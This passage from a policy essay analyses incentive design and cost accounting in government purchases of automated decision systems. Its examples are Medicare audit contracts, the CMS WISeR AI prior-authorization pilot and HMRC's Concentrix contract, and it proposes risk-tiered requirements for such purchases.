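The bonuses in these contracts are less well balanced. A perfect accuracy score adds one percentage point to an auditor's fee, and a perfect record at the first stage of appeal adds another. Reviewing claims less than six months after payment adds 1.5 points. CMS sensibly wants to influence hospitals' current behaviour, but an auditor may gain more from choosing newer claims than from making fewer mistakes.

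Suppliers may charge more for these conditions. ICD10monitor's *General Question for the Week of January 16, 2017* (2017) gives base fees of 9% to 12.5% for most types of claim. If an auditor charging 10% expected to return its fee on a fifth of the money it recovered, it would have to charge 12.5% to earn as much as if it kept every 10% fee.

### When a wrong refusal never reaches an appeal

CMS began a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Technology companies, which can use AI, decide in advance whether Medicare should pay for certain procedures, and a clinician must review every refusal. PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?* quotes the payment formula, which gives each company a percentage of the savings from requests that don't result in a paid claim.

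Under CMS's safeguards, a company earns nothing from a refusal if a later request succeeds or the provider wins an appeal. The companies must also pay for processing repeat requests, which gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time.

However, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that providers can appeal only if they perform the procedure anyway and submit a claim. If a doctor cancels the treatment after a wrong refusal, there is nothing to appeal, and the company keeps its share of the saving.

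Suppose a company earns £100 for each refusal that stands, and appeals overturn only one wrong refusal in ten. It then earns £900 from every ten wrong refusals. To remove the profit, the agency would have to take back the fee for the overturned refusal and charge a £900 penalty. A better method is to check a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed, and reduce the company's pay by the error rate in the sample. HMRC did this with Concentrix, and CMS has an independent contractor audit its recovery auditors every month.

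The early results from WISeR support both sides. In *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises a study that compared the pilot states with others over the first six months. Use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of other targeted services by about 20%, while use of untargeted services didn't change significantly. Experts generally regard the targeted procedures as low-value care, so some of the fall was probably a real saving, but the procedure counts don't show which patients needed the care.

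Cohen (2026) explains in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that government records describe delays, denials and reports of harm to patients. The records were released after a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS challenged four of the six contractors in the first three months over problems such as backlogs and questionable patterns of denials. These records show real problems, but not how many denials were wrong. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the Senate voted along party lines in July against ending the pilot.

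### Publishing forecasts next to results

A government could require each department to publish its forecast at launch and the results a year or two later, using the same headings. For Concentrix, the savings figure would have started at £1.03 billion, fallen to £405 million in March 2016 and ended at £193 million. The finance ministry could then adjust a department's next forecast based on that department's record.

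The department would also have to define its measures in advance. Claimants had about 35,000 of Concentrix's decisions overturned. That was 85% of completed reviews, 32% of the decisions to stop or change an award, and less than 4% of all investigations. All three are correct, so a press office could choose whichever suited it. The 32% is the most useful for estimating redress, although it leaves out wrong decisions that nobody challenged.

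Early figures can also mislead. CMS first reported that providers had appealed 14% of the decisions in its recovery audit trial, then raised the figure to 22.5%, according to HomeCare's *CMS Reports More RAC Demo Appeals*. Providers won 34% of those appeals, so nearly 8% of all decisions were overturned. CMS has since published appeal results by stage and region, which makes it easier to see where decisions fail.

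Publication has little effect if nobody acts on it. Departments may also respond by making cautious forecasts that they can easily beat. Cautious forecasts would be better than the usual optimistic ones, but they could lead a finance ministry to reject some good projects.

### The case against mandatory pricing

The system in the earlier worked example had a net value of £11 million a year, so each month of delay for further analysis would cost about £0.9 million. If the system runs for ten years, an extra month of testing would recover that one-time cost by lowering the yearly chance of a £300 million failure by just 0.03 percentage points. Testing that is unlikely to change the design or the decision doesn't justify any delay.

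Critics can also argue that caution lets fraud continue. MPs called the Concentrix contract "a complete failure", yet it saved an estimated £193 million for £32.5 million in payments, a return of almost 6:1. Even if HMRC's own contract staff had cost another £10 million, the return would have been about 4.5:1. Counting all the government's costs would probably not have stopped the contract.

HMRC nevertheless decided not to hire a replacement, because it concluded that the risks to customer service outweighed the benefits. Those risks barely appeared in its accounts. It paid £86,815 in compensation, although Concentrix said people whose payments were wrongly stopped waited six to eight weeks on average to get them back. A department that counts only its own spending can therefore approve a system it later considers unacceptable. Business cases should also estimate claimants' losses, even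 if only roughly.

Manual systems make mistakes too, and rules that apply only to software would protect bad manual processes. A fair comparison includes the existing process as a third bid, with its own costs for staff, errors and missed fraud. If the department doesn't know its current error rate, it can have experts re-examine a sample of old decisions.

Small buyers have a stronger objection. A town council that pays £20,000 for a tool can't spend £30,000 analysing it, and may not employ anyone able to do the analysis. *Fairness Theatre* also notes that AI can enter through cheap purchases, subscriptions and donations that avoid review.

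A central agency could test each product once and publish standard estimates of its error rate and how long its output takes to check. Procurement Magazine's *An 'Expensive Failure'* reports that Chile's digital agency has built a test environment for verifying suppliers' claims before full deployment. A council would still need to try the product on some local cases, because its residents may differ from the people in the central test. Central testing wouldn't help with products that only one council wants.

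The hardest objection is that some harms shouldn't have a price. A department that has budgeted for compensation might treat it as a fee for breaking the law. The remedy, as with Robodebt's legal problem, is to set limits first and compare costs only among the bids that meet them. A government could reject any system without a clear legal basis, ban departments from stopping payments before contacting claimants, and set a maximum number of wrong decisions. If the tender set that maximum at 10,000, bid A would be rejected however low its price.

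### Matching the requirements to the stakes

Several of these objections are weaker if the requirements depend on how much harm a system could do. The Open Contracting Partnership's *AI readiness in the public sector* recommends sorting AI systems by risk and intended use and simplifying access to low-risk ones. The table shows how this could work for pricing.

| Stakes | Example | What the buyer estimates | Conditions for launch |
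|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Drafting internal emails | Checking time, from a standard figure | Normal purchasing rules |
| Medium | Sorting general enquiries by topic | Oversight, redress and failure costs, from central tests | A trial on local cases |
| High | Flagging benefits for suspension | The same costs from the buyer's own tests, plus claimants' losses and a risk allowance from past systems | Trained reviewers in post, a reserved budget, a limit on wrong decisions and a date for publishing results |

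Purchase price is a worse guide to a system's category than the number of people affected, the worst likely harm to each and how hard that harm would be to reverse. Experiments can face lighter financial tests, as the National Audit Office suggests, but a pilot that can stop someone's income still needs the safeguards for high-stakes systems.

Departments would have an incentive to choose a lower category, so an outside reviewer could check a random sample of the systems they classify as low-stakes, including those that use only fixed rules or data matching. Departments would also have to reclassify a system when its use changes. If staff began using the enquiry-sorting tool to decide whose benefits to investigate, the department would have to pause that use until it had tested the tool for the new purpose and hired people to review the results.
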